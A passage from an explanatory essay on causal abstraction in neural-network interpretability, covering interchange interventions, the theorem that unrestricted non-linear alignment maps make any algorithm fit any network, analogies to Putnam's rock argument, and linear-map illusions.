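| Base, with the first pair's units from the source | 1, 1, 1, 0 | no | no | yes |

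The algorithm predicts that the answer will change to "yes", although both original runs gave "no". The network now has (0, 1) for the first pair and (1, 0) for the second, so it also answers "yes". Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. They repeat it for many pairs of inputs, and the interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

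Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns the activation vector into another list of numbers of the same length, in which each variable has its own places. A swap then takes three steps:

1. Run the network on the source input, apply φ to the activations at one layer, and save the numbers assigned to the variable.
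2. Run the network on the base input up to the same layer, apply φ, and replace those numbers with the saved ones.
3. Apply the inverse of φ to get back to ordinary activations, and run the remaining layers.

Researchers usually find φ with distributed alignment search, which adjusts φ until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. They normally restrict φ to a rotation of the activation space or something similar. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation was enough to find the two-variable algorithm in a trained network, where matching variables to groups of units had failed. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) restricts its map further, to a few orthogonal directions. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear.

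### A map from any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, then for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some φ makes every swap come out as the algorithm predicts. They make five assumptions:

1. It is possible in principle to list all the inputs one by one. This is true of texts and digital images.
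2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Pimentel and colleagues' argument about information relied on the same condition. Transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy it, if one ignores rounding.
3. At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
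5. The network gives the right answer to every input when nobody intervenes.

None of these assumptions says anything about how the network solves the task.

The proof constructs a map that performs the algorithm's computation itself. Suppose a network solves the two-pair task in a single step, without computing whether each pair matches. Suppose also that one of its layers has different activations for each of the 16 possible inputs. Each input can be read as a binary number, so the base input 1, 1, 1, 0 is 14 and the source input 0, 1, 1, 1 is 7. Let φ map the base activations to (14, 14, 14, 14) and the source activations to (7, 7, 7, 7), so that each entry identifies the whole input.

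Swapping the first place gives (7, 14, 14, 14), a list that no ordinary input produces. This list is enough to work out that the first pair should come from input 7 and the second from input 14, so the algorithm would answer "yes". The inverse of φ can map the list to any unused activations that make the network answer "yes". Doing the same for every possible mixed list makes the network's answer match the algorithm's after every swap.

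With infinitely many inputs, there must also be enough unused activations for φ to give each mixed list its own. A network's output changes continuously with its activations, so any activations that clearly lead to "yes" are surrounded by a region of others that do too. That region contains uncountably many points, which is enough because there are only countably many mixed lists.

The network contributes very little to this result. It has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer, but φ determines which answer each swap should give. An expressive probe that computes exclusive-or from m and n allows the same kind of mistake. Using the network's later layers to produce the answer doesn't prevent this mistake, because φ can set the activations those layers receive.

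### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

The theorem does not apply to untrained networks, since they don't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues nevertheless managed to match algorithms to them.

Their first networks had three layers of 16 units and learned the task with two pairs, using a list of four numbers for each object. The results show that a conclusion about where a network stores a variable can depend on which maps the researcher allows. With linear maps, swap accuracy fell substantially at the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer stores the two variables there in an accessible form. With non-linear maps, it was close to perfect at every layer. On networks with random weights, swap accuracy with the most complex maps still exceeded 80 per cent at the first layer, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

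One algorithm, whose only variable is a copy of the first object, stayed at around 50 per cent accuracy with every map, including non-linear ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on 1,000 swaps, it reached more than 99 per cent accuracy on those swaps, but when they used 1.28 million, it didn't exceed 55 per cent even on its training data. They found no two inputs with the same activations, so the activations probably contained the information the map needed. They conclude that their map was too small to represent the function that the proof describes.

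They then tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time. Swapping that variable's value should change which name the model gives.

The Pythia models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models matched less well after full training than they did when randomly initialised.

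On the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. This makes the linear maps look more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they may have learned part of it themselves.

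### Existence and generalisation

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. The map in the proof uses perfect knowledge of every activation and of how the network responds to it, which they compare to extreme overfitting. Training on limited data may not find such a map, and the map may not work on new inputs.

Their results on the name task depended on this. The training and test data shared names but no sentences. When they repeated the experiment on the largest model with different names in each set, they could no longer match the algorithm to the random model. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one was fairly accurate.

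The random model's perfect score therefore seems to have come from memorising how particular names appear in its activations. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure this kind of memorisation in probes. Causal tests, like probes, need to be run on new names to detect it.

However, testing on new names doesn't rule out a map that computes the variable. The trained model may represent "first name mentioned" and "name repeated later" in the same way for all names. A non-linear map could then compare the two and choose activations that produce the right answer, even for names it had never seen. The perfect score on new names is good evidence that the trained model represents something general, but weaker evidence that it uses the proposed variable.

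### Whether a rock runs every program

Philosophers faced a similar problem in 1988, when Hilary Putnam argued that on a loose enough definition of computation, an ordinary object such as a rock implements every finite automaton (a machine that moves between a fixed set of states). Suppose an automaton goes through states A, B and A. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so its states at three successive moments, r₁, r₂ and r₃, are all different. But if "A" means "r₁ or r₃" and "B" means "r₂", the rock has also gone through A, B and A.

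David Chalmers replied that this mapping describes only what happened, while a real implementation must also do the right thing in situations that didn't arise. The rock fails because nothing about it ensures that it would have followed the automaton's rules if it had started in another state. He added that the automaton's state should divide into components, each corresponding to its own part of the physical system, with the right causal relations between them.

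Causal abstraction has much the same requirements. Each variable has its own places in the list that φ produces, and swaps test what would happen if a variable had a different value. Geiger and colleagues describe Sutter and colleagues' theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, because it applies to a definition that was meant to exclude trivial cases.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a different restriction in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Under it, the claim that one system carries out another's computation is meaningful only if the translation between them needs less computing power than the problem itself. For example, someone might claim that a waterfall plays chess, given a suitable translation between chess positions and the movement of the water. If the translating program could play chess just as well without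 the waterfall, then the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess.

Requiring the map to be too weak to compute the variable itself would exclude the map in the proof, which works out the algorithm's answer to every swap. This requirement is harder to apply to the problems in these experiments. A fairly powerful map could still be too weak to play chess, but two hidden units can compute exclusive-or. For a variable that simple, the requirement leaves little besides linear maps.

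### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. If a researcher can use φ to control a network exactly as the algorithm predicts, they are inclined to say that the network implements the algorithm, however strange φ is. But they say that not every true claim of this kind explains the network's behaviour.

They give the example of a circuit that computes two things directly from its four inputs: d₁, whether the first pair matches, and d₂, the final answer. It never computes whether the second pair matches, but this is easy to recover because the second pair matches exactly when d₁ and d₂ are equal. A translation that makes this comparison turns the circuit into the two-variable algorithm. But to change whether the first pair matches while keeping the second pair fixed, a researcher has to rewire the unit that computes d₂.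 The circuit implements the algorithm by their definition, though many people would say it solves the task another way.

They argue that an algorithm is a good explanation of a system when it predicts what the system does in new cases. Suppose a child has solved the task with shapes and faces, and also knows up from down. If she really works out whether each pair matches, she should be able to solve the task when the second pair is two arrows. An algorithm matched to her brain by a contrived map would give no reason to expect this. Likewise, a map that fits the way a network normally works is more likely to stay accurate on new inputs.

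This is a sensible answer to when an algorithm explains something, and the results with new names support it. But Geiger and colleagues somewhat overstate how well φ's complexity protects against trivial matches in practice. They write that multi-layered reversible networks could not even learn the required maps, but the networks failed only on the algorithm that copies the first object. They learned the maps for the other algorithms almost perfectly.

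Their answer also leaves open which maps researchers should allow. They suggest that linear maps may suit some systems and tasks but not others, and note that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. Generalisation can help researchers choose between maps, but only if they know what the system should do in new cases.

### When linear maps mislead

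Restricting φ to linear functions blocks the construction in the proof, but a linear map can still pass a causal test for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues (2024) call one such failure an interpretability illusion. In Sutter and colleagues' description, changing a subspace of the activations can alter the model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, instead of changing the feature that normally controls that behaviour.

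A network with one input and three hidden units can produce the illusion. The input x is 1 or −1, the hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit carries the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so the output depends only on the third.

The direction (1, 1, 0) leaves out the third unit. If the base input is 1 and the source input is −1, swapping the part of the activations along this direction changes (1, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 1). The output changes from 1 to −2 + 1 = −1, which is the source's output. The direction passes the test perfectly because it reads the input from a unit that the network ignores and writes it to one that is normally inactive.

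In a reply, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the interventions and are not necessarily a basic flaw in the method. They added that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. In the example, the direction (1, 1, 0) does give a researcher control over the output, so there is no illusion under a definition that requires only control. But a researcher who used it to learn how the network normally computes its output would get the wrong answer. Monitoring a model requires understanding the normal computation, since nobody performs a swap while the model is in use.

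*Parasite Features* (2026) finds a related problem in which a linear map links causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the proposed variable. More expressive maps make such false matches more likely. In one case, a map more expressive than a rotation made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Because the model may represent the variable non-linearly, the paper still recommends trying expressive maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers check for false matches.

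### Restrictions that causal tests still need

Other work treats the theorem as a reason to add restrictions. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) concedes that its measure cannot exclude maps made complex enough to pass. It uses three partial remedies: giving each variable in the algorithm a separate group of variables in the system, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once to test how they interact. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a representation using only linear maps that never make a vector longer. Such a map cannot magnify a tiny difference between activations into a large one.

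Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. They advise using a linear map if there is reason to think a model stores a feature linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, as accuracy-complexity curves do for probes. Such a comparison could show differences like the one in the Pythia results, where a linear map came close to a perfect match on a trained model but a random model needed a map with several layers. That difference is better evidence that training produced the variable than a perfect score with the largest map would be.

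A causal test of a truth probe adds evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. The evidence is most convincing if the researcher fixes a simple map in advance, tests it on new topics, and shows that an equally simple map fails on a random network. The intervention should also affect behaviour that wasn't used to choose the map. For example, if a researcher finds a direction by changing the labels TRUE and FALSE, moving the model's activations along it should also change what the model infers from the statement.

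A causal test may confirm the wrong feature when a model uses a correlate of truth, as with Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text. To separate truth from likelihood, researchers need cases where changing one should have a different effect from changing the other.

Causal tests are least helpful when the information has no effect on anything researchers can check. Suppose a screen hides a diamond from every camera, and the predictor represents the diamond as stolen. If a researcher changes that representation so that it represents the diamond as safe, the predicted footage should stay the same. It would also stay the same if the readout had identified activations unrelated to the diamond and the researcher had changed those instead.
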